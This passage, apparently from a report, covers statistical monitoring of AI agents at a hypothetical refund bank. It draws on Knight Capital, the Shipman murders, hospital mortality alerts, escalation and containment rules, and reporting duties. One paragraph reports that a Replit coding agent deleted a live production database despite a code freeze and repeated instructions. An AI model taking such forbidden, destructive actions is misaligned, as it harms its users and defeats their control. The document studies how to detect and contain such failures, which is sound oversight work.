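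Financial firms have more experience with alerts about single payments, which they use to look for fraud and money laundering. The share of alerts that are real, called precision, can be low even when the system is rarely wrong. Suppose 200 of the refund bank's 400,000 daily card payments are fraudulent, and its fraud system flags 80% of those and 0.5% of honest payments. Staff then receive 160 real alerts and about 2,000 false ones a day, so precision is about 7%. At five minutes each, reviewing the alerts takes 180 hours a day, which is full-time work for more than 22 people. With half as many reviewers, the bank would have to leave half the alerts unread or spend half as long on each.

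Precision figures from fraud and money-laundering detection are a poor guide to how precise a monitor of an agent's action distribution would be, because each of that monitor's alarms concerns thousands of cases. The figures also depend on who decides whether an alert was real. In card fraud, the customer's word or a chargeback usually settles the question. In money laundering, the bank rarely finds out whether a customer it reported was guilty, so the share of alerts that end in a report reflects the reviewers' judgement as much as the system's accuracy.

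### Knight Capital's unread emails

On 1 August 2012, order software at the American stockbroker Knight Capital made over 4 million unintended trades in about 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than 460 million dollars. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) gives an unusually full account of what Knight's staff could have noticed and when. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

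Knight's software split each customer order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. Knight had stopped using one of its functions, called Power Peg, in 2003 but left the code on its servers. A counter stopped the function once the customer's order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved that counter elsewhere in the code and did not retest Power Peg. In July 2012 it installed new code that reused the switch that had once turned on Power Peg, but a technician did not install it on one of the eight servers. When customer orders with the switch turned on reached that server, Power Peg started and ran without the counter to stop it. It handled 212 customer orders and made an average of about 19,000 trades for each.

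The first signal came at about 8:01 a.m., when an internal system began emailing a group of staff about an error, "Power Peg disabled", caused by the missed server. It sent 97 of these emails before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. Nobody acted on them before trading began or used them afterwards to find the cause.

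The emails identified the faulty function almost an hour and a half before the market opened, so better statistics would have added little. Knight had no rule for interpreting such messages, deciding who should review them or judging when one was serious enough to stop the software. If hundreds of similar messages arrived on ordinary days, 97 more would have been easy to overlook, which is a reason to count them as well as read them. The SEC concluded that a procedure for including the messages in Knight's monitoring could have prevented the loss.

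A second signal came when the market opened and senior staff saw a large position building up in an account that held trades the firm could not match to customer orders. The account had a $2 million limit, but the limit was not connected to anything that could stop new orders, and Knight's unwanted positions eventually reached about $6.65 billion. The monitoring screen raised no automatic alerts and did not display the limits, so staff had to remember them. It also lagged when trading was heavy.

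Knight had no procedures for serious incidents, so its technicians looked for the fault while the software kept trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that had it, which made matters worse because the old function then started on those servers too. The refund bank could make a similar mistake if it restored an old prompt after an alarm without knowing whether the new one was at fault. Taking the agent out of service first would at least stop the losses.

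Knight's loss works out at about 115 dollars per trade, not far from the 60 euros that the refund bank pays for a wrong closure, but Knight's losses built up much faster. Knight lost an average of 10 million dollars a minute. At that rate, a five-minute discussion cost about 50 million dollars, and only an automatic stop could have been fast enough. The refund agent's fault costs 1,200 euros a day, which leaves people time to investigate.

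Knight had also had a warning from a smaller incident the year before. In October 2011, one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to produce live prices, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but, according to the SEC, did not ask whether its controls could stop mistaken orders from other systems.

Knight Capital's software followed fixed instructions, and its output changed so abruptly that simply comparing the orders going in with those coming out would have exposed the fault within seconds. The case is therefore strong evidence that firms can ignore clear signals, but it doesn't show how well anyone can detect faint ones.

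### Deaths among Harold Shipman's patients

Harold Shipman, an English GP, murdered patients for more than two decades before his arrest in 1998. A public inquiry counted 215 confirmed and 45 probable victims. Most were older women, and each death on its own aroused little suspicion. In January 1986, relatives found an 81-year-old woman with her usual winter chest trouble dead on her sofa after Shipman had been due to visit. The inquiry concluded 16 years later that he must have killed her.

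The total was much more revealing. Spiegelhalter and Best (2004) recount in *Shipman's statistical legacy* that the medical professor Richard Baker compared the death certificates Shipman had signed with those signed by other local GPs, counting only patients who had died at home or in the practice. Among those aged 65 or over, he estimated 224 more deaths than expected, without having to establish which deaths were murders. A year later, the inquiry confirmed almost exactly that number of victims in the same age group.

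That analysis came too late to save anyone. In *Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests*, Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues (2003) examined how the evidence would have looked as it accumulated. They applied a test closely related to the CUSUM to past data on Shipman's patients aged 65 and over, on child heart surgery at Bristol Royal Infirmary, and on adult heart surgery. The test is risk-adjusted, meaning it compares the deaths with the number expected for those patients, much as the refund bank can compare closures with the rate expected for each type of claim.

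Such a test needs a limit that balances two mistakes, accusing a normal doctor and missing one whose patients die at, say, twice the expected rate. With such a limit, the test could have detected Shipman at the end of 1985, about 13 years before his arrest. Spiegelhalter later wrote in *Witness Statement of Professor Sir David Spiegelhalter* that detection was possible after around 40 deaths, and that over 200 more might have been prevented. The date and the death count do not quite agree, because the woman who died in January 1986 was the 65th victim on the inquiry's list. The two estimates may count different groups of patients.

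Detection was possible only in theory, because nobody collected death rates by GP at the time. Researchers who later tried to monitor GPs had to link several national datasets to get one number per doctor per year. The refund bank, by contrast, has its agent's decisions in one log.

### The other doctors the charts flagged

The Shipman Inquiry commissioned a team at Imperial College London to find out whether GPs could be monitored routinely. In *Following Shipman*, Aylin, Best and colleagues (2003) ran CUSUM charts on annual deaths for 1,009 GPs in five English health authorities from 1993 to 1999. Death rates differed more than 30-fold between doctors even after adjustment for patients' ages, so the team allowed for extra variation from unrecorded differences between patients. It also allowed for the number of doctors tested.

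With a strict limit, 12 doctors, including Shipman, triggered an alarm at some point in the seven years. With a looser limit, 33 did, and the team calculated a 97% rate of successful detection and a 5% false alarm rate for that limit.

Spiegelhalter and Best describe the team's measure as equivalent to the share of alarms that are incorrect, so a value of 5% is compatible with 33 alarms and only one known murderer. On that reading, about two of the 33 alarms came from chance, and most of the other doctors did have more deaths than expected. These alarms resemble the refund agent's alarm caused by the travel card, because the charts detected a real excess that had an innocent explanation.

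*An investigation into GPs with high patient mortality rates* (Billett, Kendall and Old, 2005) examines five of the 11 other doctors flagged under the strict limit, all from West Sussex. The table covers the year each doctor's chart crossed the limit. Expected deaths are adjusted for patients' age and sex, and the nursing-home column includes private hospitals.

| Doctor | Deaths | Expected deaths | Died in nursing homes | Died in residential homes |
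|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 34 | 10% | 54% |
| B | 41 | 18 | 61% | 7% |
| C | 50 | 21 | 60% | 0% |
| D | 59 | 41 | 29% | 34% |
| E | 57 | 33 | 30% | 21% |

Together, the five doctors had about 110 more deaths than expected in one year each. Doctor C alone had 29 more, while Baker's estimate for Shipman averages around ten a year. According to evidence submitted to the Thirlwall Inquiry, a later public inquiry into the deaths of babies at a hospital, Shipman's death rate was extreme, but some other GPs had higher ones. A health authority that first investigated the GP with the highest death rate would therefore not have started with Shipman.

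Two experienced GPs read the notes of 153 patients and found no evidence of poor care. Billett and colleagues concluded that the five doctors probably looked after an unusually high number of care-home residents, who have high death rates. The researchers could not confirm this directly because the patient register did not record who lived in a care home.

In 39 of the 153 cases, neither reviewer was sure that they would have signed the death certificate. Poor notes explained why the recorded illness often did not fit the stated cause of death, which had made these cases look suspicious at first. The notes were frequently too thin for any judgement. A bank could face the same problem after an alarm. If the refund agent's log records only that it closed a case, a reviewer cannot tell whether the closure was right, and the investigation will be inconclusive however good the monitor was.

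The researchers called the work time-consuming and costly, and it covered only five doctors for one year each. The reviewers also knew whom they were investigating and why. Billett and colleagues warn against stopping at the nursing-home explanation, because care in such homes can be poor. Likewise, even if a surge in flight claims explains extra closures at the refund bank, some of those closures could still be wrong.

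Place of death would have distinguished Shipman from these five doctors better than total deaths did. His victims typically died at home or in his practice, but only 23 of the 257 deaths among the five doctors' patients occurred outside hospitals, hospices and care homes. As with a separate count of closures, this check works only if someone knows which deaths to count separately. It would have missed a murderer who worked in nursing homes, because the killings would have been hidden among the ordinary deaths there.

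### Bristol and comparisons between hospitals

The serious failings in child heart surgery at Bristol in the 1980s and 1990s were easier to detect statistically. Spiegelhalter, who led the statistical team for the public inquiry, later described "clear water" between Bristol and the 11 other centres, whose results were fairly close together, The Independent reported. When comparable units do the same work, one that is much worse stands out without a sophisticated test.

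A bank that runs the same agent in several countries could compare the copies in this way if the claims are similar. It would find a fault in one country's tools or instructions but miss the supplier's update, which changes every copy at once and so leaves the differences between them unchanged.

*Evaluation of an automated safety surveillance system* applied the risk-adjusted test to 23,020 heart bypass operations in Massachusetts between 2002 and 2007. The limit was set to detect at least a doubling of the expected odds of death within 30 days, with a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 10% chance of missing such a rise. Across 83 yearly hospital results, the test gave six alerts at three hospitals. The state's public reports had identified five cases at two hospitals.

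The close agreement suggests that an automated test can find much of what a slower official review finds. However, the state's reports were also a statistical classification of the same deaths, so the agreement doesn't establish that any of those hospitals provided bad care.

### What happens after an alarm

English hospitals provide a rare record of such alarms in routine use. *National hospital mortality surveillance system* describes how a unit at Imperial College began generating monthly alerts about deaths in 2007, separately for each group of diagnoses and procedures. The paper credits the system with a critical part in detecting problems at Mid Staffordshire, a hospital trust later investigated by a public inquiry. Companies sell similar tools to hospitals, but the researchers knew of no published work on how hospitals respond to them.

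*Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system*, a study by the team behind the alerts, reports that the relative risk of death was 38% lower a month after an alert and 52% lower after six months. Most of that fall came before a hospital would have had time to receive the letter and change anything, so the alerts may not have caused it.

Regression to the mean may explain much of this. Alerts occur when the count is unusually high, which is partly due to chance, so the count would usually fall afterwards even without intervention. The researchers estimated that chance alone could have caused one in five alerts, even with high thresholds, and they found it hard to discern any real effect of the system.

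The refund bank could easily be misled in the same way. Suppose the agent is working as approved but closes 34 cases one day by chance, which triggers an alarm on the daily chart. That evening someone rewrites the prompt. Even if the new prompt makes no difference, the expected count for the next day is 20, a fall of 41%. The bank would then believe it had found and repaired a fault, and it would be using an untested prompt. It should judge the repair by whether audited cases were wrong before and right afterwards, not by whether the count fell.

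According to The Independent, Spiegelhalter told the Thirlwall Inquiry that no statistical monitoring system could show why something had happened. Evidence from medicine supports him, because the same kind of chart flagged both a murderer and doctors with many patients in care homes, and people had to read the medical notes to tell them apart.

### Harm done in a single action

All these methods need repeated actions. In July 2025, a coding agent on the software platform Replit reportedly deleted a live production database, although its user had frozen all changes and repeatedly told it not to make any. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) includes the case among 487 publicly disclosed events involving AI agents and similar systems. Counting actions would have detected the problem too late, as it would with one large payment to the wrong account.

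The agent was able to delete the database despite the user's instructions because its account had permission to do so. Without that permission, it could not have deleted the database, whatever it decided to do. The refund agent needs permission to read claims, write decisions and pay refunds up to a set amount, but not to delete customer records. The bank should therefore withhold that permission rather than rely on a prompt that forbids deletion.

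*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) cites the *International AI Safety Report 2026* for the finding that people have fewer chances to intervene when an agent fails. Limits on an agent's authority take effect without anyone intervening. They can also cover totals, the control Knight lacked. For example, the refund bank could let the agent close at most 60 cases a day and send the rest to staff. Normal variation around 20 closures a day would almost never reach that cap. If a fault made the agent close every case it saw, the bank would owe at most 3,600 euros a day instead of 120,000. But the supplier's update, which raises closures to about 40 a day, would stay under the cap nearly every day, so the bank would still need a CUSUM to detect it.

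Kumar and colleagues classify 92 of their 487 records as failures without an attacker, and 87 of those caused real harm. These numbers cannot give failure rates, because nobody knows how many agents were running without incident. Most of the other records describe weaknesses that researchers reported or demonstrated, which rarely involved damage. The catalogue leaves out non-generative models that decide eligibility, which would exclude many credit-scoring systems.

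The catalogue by Kumar and colleagues also likely contains far fewer slow failures than sudden ones, because they include an event only if they can find a public source for it. The owner of a deleted database notices and complains within hours, which creates such a source. An agent that closes twenty extra claims a day would appear in the catalogue only if the bank first detected the drift and then disclosed it.

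## Deciding when an alarm becomes an incident

Knight Capital had no rule for deciding when a message about an error was serious. A bank that monitors its agents needs a written one. Otherwise, one manager may declare an incident on the same evidence that leads another to close the ticket.

### A rule the bank could write down

The refund bank's rule might read as follows.

1. When an alarm occurs, the agent's owner opens a record and has one working day to check for data faults, a changed mix of cases and known changes to the agent.
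2. Unless a data fault or the case mix explains the whole shift, a reviewer audits a random sample of the affected action by the end of the next working day and estimates the excess of wrong actions. An unfinished check counts as no explanation.
3. The bank declares a sub-threshold incident if harmful drift is at least 50% probable. It also declares one if the audit finds an excess and projected harm would cross a materiality threshold before the next review.
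4. Otherwise the bank closes the alarm or sets a date for another sample.

The check for data faults comes first because it is quick and because data faults and real drift need different responses. Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026) compare ways of responding to changes in a model's data in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, and point out that corrupted data and real drift can look alike to a detector, but that adapting a model to corrupted data is an error. The check also needs no labels, so staff can do it weeks before complaints and chargebacks arrive.

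Knowing what changed in the agent isn't enough to close the alarm. If the supplier had announced its update, the bank would know why closures had doubled, but customers would still be losing just as much money. In the travel card case, the audit would find that the extra document requests were correct, so the bank could close the alarm and approve a new reference distribution.

The 50% level follows roughly from costs. Suppose opening an incident by mistake costs 1,000 euros in staff time, and waiting a day for another sample costs 1,200 euros if the drift is harmful. If the probability of harmful drift is P, opening the incident has the lower expected cost once P × 1,200 exceeds (1 − P) × 1,000, which happens when P is above about 45%. A bank whose agent can do more damage in a day should choose a lower level.

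After the supplier's update, a well-calibrated CUSUM raises the alarm at about the end of the first day. On the second day, staff find that the records are complete, the mix of claims is normal and nobody at the bank has changed anything. On the third day, a reviewer reads 16 of the closures and finds ten wrong, where about four would be normal. If the bank declares an incident that evening, the update will have cost it 3,600 euros by then.

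### Projected harm

The second condition in the rule needs a forecast:

projected harm = n × d × c × (days since the change began + days until the next review + days needed to act),

where n, d and c are again the cases a day, the rise in the share of wrong actions and the cost of each. The last time the CUSUM stood at zero gives a reasonable estimate of when the change began.

Three days into the fault, with the next review 30 days away and one day needed to act, projected harm is 1,200 euros a day for 34 days, or 40,800 euros. With quarterly reviews, the period is 94 days and projected harm is 112,800 euros, which is over the 100,000-euro threshold. So the same fault can satisfy the condition at one bank and not at another only because their committees meet at different intervals.

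Sixteen closures give only a rough estimate. The true share of wrong closures could plausibly be from 35% to 85%, so the daily cost could be between about 550 and 1,740 euros, or about 52,000 to 163,000 euros over 94 days. The bank should record this range along with the central figure, and read more closures if the decision depends on where in the range the true cost falls.

The formula also assumes that harm continues at a constant rate. If the agent treats its past closures as precedents and the excess grows by 2% a day, the harm over the 90 days before a quarterly review would total about 297,000 euros instead of 108,000.

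### A thousand monitors

Suppose a large bank watches several actions of each of its many agents, using 1,000 monitors that each follow 2,000 cases a day. Suppose also that ten real drifts occur a year, each a doubling like the refund agent's. The table compares two limits, using the simple rules for run length and delay given earlier.

| | One false alarm per monitor a year | One per monitor every 100 years |
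|---|---|---|
| False alarms a year | 1,000 | 10 |
| Real drifts a year | 10 | 10 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 1% | 50% |
| Limit h | 13.5 | 18.1 |
| Detection delay | 1.7 days | 2.3 days |

The stricter limit avoids 990 investigations a year, which saves 495,000 euros at 500 euros each. But each real drift goes undetected for about 0.6 days longer, which costs some 700 euros, or 7,000 for all ten. If the limits are calibrated by simulation, the detection delay is shorter under both limits, but the difference is about the same.

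The trade-off is less attractive for small drifts. If the closure rate rises only to 1.1%, the stricter limit delays detection by 47 days and adds 94 wrong closures per drift. The bank still saves money overall by having fewer alarms, but the extra wrong closures harm customers.

The share of alarms that are real also affects how staff should read an audit. The earlier test, which looks for at least eight wrong closures among 16, detects the refund agent's fault 90% of the time and gives a false positive 3% of the time. If 1% of alarms are real, a positive result raises the probability of harmful drift to only about 23%, because out of 1,000 alarms, about 30 false ones and nine real ones would test positive. A second positive sample would raise it to about 90%. If half of all alarms are real, one positive sample raises it to 97%. A reviewer who ignores the share of real alarms will declare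 too many incidents at a bank with sensitive monitors.

### When the reference is wrong

The favourable trade-off depends on the time between false alarms growing exponentially with h, which happens only if the monitor's description of normal behaviour is right.

In the earlier case, a CUSUM was tuned to 1.1% at a bank whose true normal rate is 1.08%. Its total climbs even when nothing has changed, so the time to a false alarm grows only in proportion to the limit, h. Raising h from 13.5 to 18.1 extends that time from 228 days to about 305 days, but the bank expected 100 years. If 100 of the 1,000 monitors had this error, they would produce about 120 false alarms a year, and 7% of all alarms would be real instead of 50%.

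A CUSUM tuned to detect a doubling is less affected by the same error, and its time between false alarms still increases about 40-fold instead of 100-fold. But if closures come in batches of five, the increase is only about 2.5-fold, because three or four batches close together can push the total over almost any limit the bank would choose.

In *Guaranteed Conditional Performance of Control Charts via Bootstrap Methods*, Gandy and Kvaløy (2011) set a CUSUM to an average run length of 100 observations and estimated the normal mean from past data. Even with 1,000 past observations, estimation error alone could make a particular chart's run length differ substantially from 100. Adjusting the limit so that the average across all possible charts was 100 made short run lengths more common, because a few charts with very long run lengths dominated the average. *A Review of Measurement System Uncertainty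 Handoffs Across the Manufacturing Decision Lifecycle* (2026) also notes that early false alarms can become more likely even when the average run length increases.

Gandy and Kvaløy's remedy is to resample the past data and choose a limit that gives a run length of at least 100 with 90% probability. They found that this slowed detection only modestly. The method protects against an unlucky reference sample, but not against a reference month that was unlike the rest of the year.

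The bank can also check the promised false alarm rate directly. A thousand monitors with the stricter limit should produce about ten false alarms a year. If staff have investigated 40 alarms by the end of the first month and found nothing, the reference is almost certainly wrong, and raising the limit again would be a poor fix.

### Controlling the share of false alarms

The people who handle alarms may care less about each monitor's average run length than about the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported changes that are false.

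*Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (Dandapanthula and Ramdas, 2025) proves that any monitoring procedure with a finite average run length (the average time to a false alarm when nothing has changed) has a worst-case false discovery rate (the expected share of reported alarms that are false) of 100%. If no agent ever changes, a false alarm still comes eventually, and every alarm the bank reports at that moment is false. Making alarms rarer delays that report but doesn't lower the worst-case rate.

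They propose limiting the error in proportion to the expected monitoring time, a measure they call "error over patience". The bank might accept a false discovery rate of 10% over an expected year of monitoring, or 730,000 cases per monitor. This gives

α = 0.1 ÷ 730,000.

Each monitor runs an e-detector. The bank sorts the values and reports the top k monitors if each of them has a value of at least

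K ÷ (k × α),

where K is the number of monitors. It uses the largest k for which this is true. With 1,000 monitors, a single drifting agent needs a value of 7.3 billion, which corresponds to an h of 22.7 and a delay of about 2.9 days for a doubling.

The method has an advantage when several agents change together. If the supplier's update affects 50 agents, each agent's e-detector needs to reach only a fiftieth of that value, and the delay falls to about 2.4 days. A supplier's update is likely to change several agents at once, so the method fits the refund bank's problem well. It works even if the agents are dependent, as long as each e-detector remains valid when the bank also looks at the others, but it doesn't correct a wrong reference.

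A bank that knows roughly how often drift occurs can use a simpler rule. According to *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (Halme and Koivunen, 2026), the same threshold on the probability of change works for every monitor. If the bank reports an agent only when that probability is at least 90%, on average at most 10% of its reports are false. If each monitor has one real drift every 100 years, the rule takes about 2.6 days to detect a doubling. However, the 10% limit is an average based on the assumed frequency of drift, and few banks have run agents long enough to know that frequency.

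### The limit that costs least

Engineers have chosen alarm limits by cost since the 1950s. *A Multi-objective Economic Statistical Design of the CUSUM chart* (2024) traces the approach to a model that Duncan published in 1956, and describes its aim as minimising the expected cost per hour. A simple version for one of the bank's monitors is

yearly cost = F × N ÷ A + r × d × c × ln A ÷ I.

Here F is the cost of a false alarm, N the number of cases a year, A the average run length, r the number of real drifts a year and I the information per case. The first term is the cost of false alarms and the second the harm done before detection. Raising A lowers the first and increases the second. The total is lowest when

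A = F × N × I ÷ (r × d × c).

Dividing the number of false alarms by the number of real drifts gives a more useful form:

false alarms per real drift = d × c ÷ (F × I).

A bank can decide how many false alarms to accept for each real one without knowing how often its agents will drift, but it needs that frequency to turn the ratio into a limit.

For the refund agent, with F at 500 euros, the ratio is 0.6 ÷ (500 × 0.0039), or about 0.3, so the 1,000 monitors should give about three false alarms for every ten real drifts. For a rise to 1.1%, the ratio is about 2.5, so a bank that wants to find small drifts has to accept that most alarms will be false. The ratio is higher because each case gives so little information that a strict limit would delay detection by weeks.

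The cost of a false alarm, F, depends on what the bank does after an alarm. If each alarm automatically suspended the agent and a false alarm cost 8,000 euros, the bank should accept only about one false alarm per 50 real drifts. Narayanan and Nagaraj point out that a single limit merges the decision to investigate an agent with the decision to take it offline. With two limits, the bank can investigate early and suspend the agent automatically later. For a doubling, raising F from 500 to 8,000 euros adds only about eight hours to the delay, if the reference is right.

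The formula also assumes that each day of delay does the same harm. For harm that compounds, Halme and Koivunen describe a CUSUM that adds a small constant to its total at every step. If harm grows by 2% a day, the constant is negligible compared with the information per case when the rate doubles. When the rate rises only to 1.1%, the constant is a fifth of the information per case, so compounding harm mainly justifies more sensitive monitoring of small drifts.

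### Matching the response to the evidence

A bank has several options between ignoring an alarm and switching off the agent. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues propose starting with closer monitoring, then reducing the agent's authority, then isolating it in a test environment, and finally shutting it down in a controlled way. The table adapts this sequence to the refund agent.

| Evidence | Response | Cost if the alarm is false |
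|---|---|---|
| An alarm | More sampling: a reviewer reads 16 closures | 80 minutes, once |
| Data and case mix don't explain it | Lower limits: staff decide any case that would be the agent's 26th closure of the day or later | Less than one case a day |
| Harmful drift at least 50% probable | Human approval of every closure | About 20 cases a day |
| Severe harm that narrower limits cannot contain | Suspension | At least 1,500 customers a day wait longer |

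If the fault concerned payments, the second step would be to lower the maximum refund. The cap of 25 closures a day does little damage when the agent is sound, because the agent usually closes about 20 cases a day and rarely exceeds the cap. After the update, the cap sends about 15 cases a day to staff. Having staff approve every closure stops the rest of the harm and takes about three hours a day. On these figures, approval would be worthwhile even without drift, since about five of the usual 20 closures are wrong. The bank couldn't have staff approve all 500 daily declines.

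Suspending the agent also harms customers. Deciding 2,000 claims a day by hand at ten minutes each takes 333 hours, or about 42 people working full time. If the bank can find only ten, they clear 480 claims on the first day and leave 1,520 customers waiting, nearly 700 of whom are owed money. At 3 euros per delayed claim and 40 euros an hour in wages, that day costs about 7,800 euros, to prevent 1,200 euros of harm, and the backlog grows every day after that. If the agent were closing every claim it saw, the harm would be 120,000 euros a day, so even a 7% chance of that would justify suspension.

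Suspending the agent also stops the bank from collecting evidence on its new decisions. While staff approve closures, they label about 40 cases a day, so the bank learns quickly whether the agent is still at fault. If the agent were suspended, the bank would have to replay old cases to find out.

How strong the evidence must be also depends on whether the firm has to prove that errors are excessive or that they are tolerable. The test by Podkopaev and Ramdas uses a lower bound on the error rate, so it requires proof of harm. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2026) uses an upper bound. Its controller audits a random sample of recent cases and hands decisions to people unless the audit shows that the current error rate is tolerable. In tests on two image datasets and a synthetic stream, it kept periods of excessive error close to zero with moderate use of resources.

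When errors are rare, it takes many audits to show that an agent is safe enough. If the refund bank tolerates an error rate of 1.5% and finds no errors in 100 audits, the rate could still be 3%, so the agent would stay restricted. To lift the restriction, the bank would need about 200 audits without an error, and more if it repeatedly checked the upper bound on the error rate.

Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* suggests where that expense is worthwhile. It argues that detection should be stronger when stakes are high, actions are hard to reverse and the agent has wide-ranging tools, and it lists financial transactions as irreversible. The refund bank can reopen a closed case and apologise, but recovering a payment from a stranger is much harder. The bank could therefore reasonably require proof of harm before restricting an agent's ability to close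 cases, but proof of safety before letting a suspect agent continue to pay out large sums.

A policy that chooses among several responses to an alarm can do worse than a simpler one. Sadeghian and colleagues compared a graded policy, which could retrain a model, alert staff or restore the previous version, with six simpler policies on 13 data streams. They had predicted that the graded policy would never do meaningfully worse than the others. When retraining costs were low, policies that retrained frequently did best. At higher costs, the graded policy beat three simpler ones at once on only four streams, and only within a limited range of costs. On the stream of corrupted data, which was meant to show the value of restoring an old version, the graded policy lost to policies that simply retrained.

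These results came from prediction models whose errors were all weighted equally, so they may not carry over to a bank's agents. They are still a good reason to estimate what each step will cost before adding it. If approving closures costs so little, the bank might skip the cap and go straight to approval.

The bank should also write down how a restriction ends. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues would let the firm reduce an agent's authority immediately but require a person to approve the evidence before restoring it. For the refund agent, that evidence could be a fixed number of closures in which the error rate is back to normal.

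### The case against classifying early

Alert fatigue is the most practical objection. Partnership on AI warns that poorly calibrated monitoring may overwhelm operators, and 1,010 alarms a year, of which ten are real, would probably do that. When drifts are large and the reference is right, the arithmetic above shows that a stricter limit removes most false alarms and barely weakens detection, but this doesn't solve the problem for small drifts. A bank that can't staff the investigations should monitor fewer actions and review every alarm.

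Under DORA, a firm can classify incidents early without flooding supervisors with trivial reports, because incidents below the reporting threshold stay in the firm's own records. In Britain, it is less clear what to report because the FCA is interested in significant near misses. A firm there needs a separate test for what it tells the regulator, or cautious staff will report everything.

The legal risk of recording an early judgment is harder to dismiss. If a bank writes "harmful drift probable" on the third day, that record would help a customer who suffers a loss on the fortieth. Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Predictable Paths* that reports on security incidents involving agents may be used in audits and liability assessments. Experts they consulted also worried that the reports could leak sensitive data. A bank might conclude that it is safer not to keep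 such records.

But the bank would be responsible for its agent's decisions with or without the record. Aldridge and Krawciw cite a tribunal that held an airline liable for its chatbot. The logs and customers' complaints would exist anyway, and a record of prompt action could help the bank's defence. This argument fails if the bank records a problem and then does nothing, so a firm that isn't prepared to act on its classifications has reason to fear them.

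The most serious objection is that the rule could make monitoring worse. If each alarm brings work and awkward questions, the agent's owner has a reason to choose a limit the agent will almost never cross. Gomez and colleagues describe a similar problem among AI developers, who can see most hazards early but have the least incentive to report them. The bank has to take the choice of limit away from owners, because urging them to be honest won't remove their reason to choose a lax one.

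### When the bank is taken to know

DORA's deadlines for the first report run from classification as major and from awareness, and a sub-threshold record bears on both.

The record should give separate times for the alarm, the end of the first check, the audit result and the classification. Otherwise, a supervisor might treat the time of the alarm as the time the bank became aware of the incident. With separate times, the bank can argue that on the first day it knew only that a count had risen, and that it learned of the harm on the third. That argument is plausible if the check took two days but weak if the alarm sat unread for three weeks, so a time limit on the check protects the bank as well as its customers.

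A bank could not reliably delay its reporting deadline by avoiding a record. The SEC reconstructed the morning of Knight's trading failure from emails that nobody had read, and an investigator could use a bank's logs and messages in a similar way. The investigator may then give as much weight to what staff could have known as to what they wrote down.

The projection needs care because DORA's economic threshold covers losses that are likely to exceed 100,000 euros. If the refund bank writes that the fault will cost 112,800 euros by the next review, it has arguably stated that the fault meets the threshold. It should therefore project the cost both with the agent left alone and with the planned restriction in place. If staff approve every closure from the fourth day, the redress stays near 3,600 euros, but this lower figure is credible only if the restriction takes effect.

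Firms also have to keep records long enough to investigate drift they discover late. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that the EU AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs, where it applies, may expire before anyone notices an attack that builds up in small steps. A drift of two wrong closures a day can also go unnoticed for months, and the bank would then need the old logs to find the affected customers.

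### Who sets and reviews the limits

De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues follow the three lines of defence that banks already use. The business unit runs the agent and answers for customer outcomes. An independent risk function sets policy, challenges the metrics and oversees containment. Internal audit checks that the controls work. Under their framework, the chief risk officer or the risk committee is accountable for monitoring how the whole population of agents behaves.

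On that model, the risk function should set the alarm limits, the 50% level and the length of each check. The owner could make a monitor more sensitive but would need approval to make it less sensitive. Nobody should change a limit while an alarm is open. The risk function should review the limits after every approved change to the agent or its reference, and at least once a year.

Many firms may have nobody in these roles yet. In a LinkedIn poll by Aldridge and Krawciw, 88% of finance professionals reported no operational governance framework for agents, but this is weak evidence because the respondents chose to take part. They also found that, of 75 large American money managers that disclosed using AI in regulatory filings, only 24 reported a formal governance policy.

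A limit of 18.1 means nothing to most people, so a committee needs to know how many customers an agent would harm before the alarm goes off. The risk function could get that figure from the relabelling test described earlier, without telling the owner which dates it had chosen. If the test showed 300 wrong closures before the alarm, the committee would know that the limit was too high, whoever had set it.
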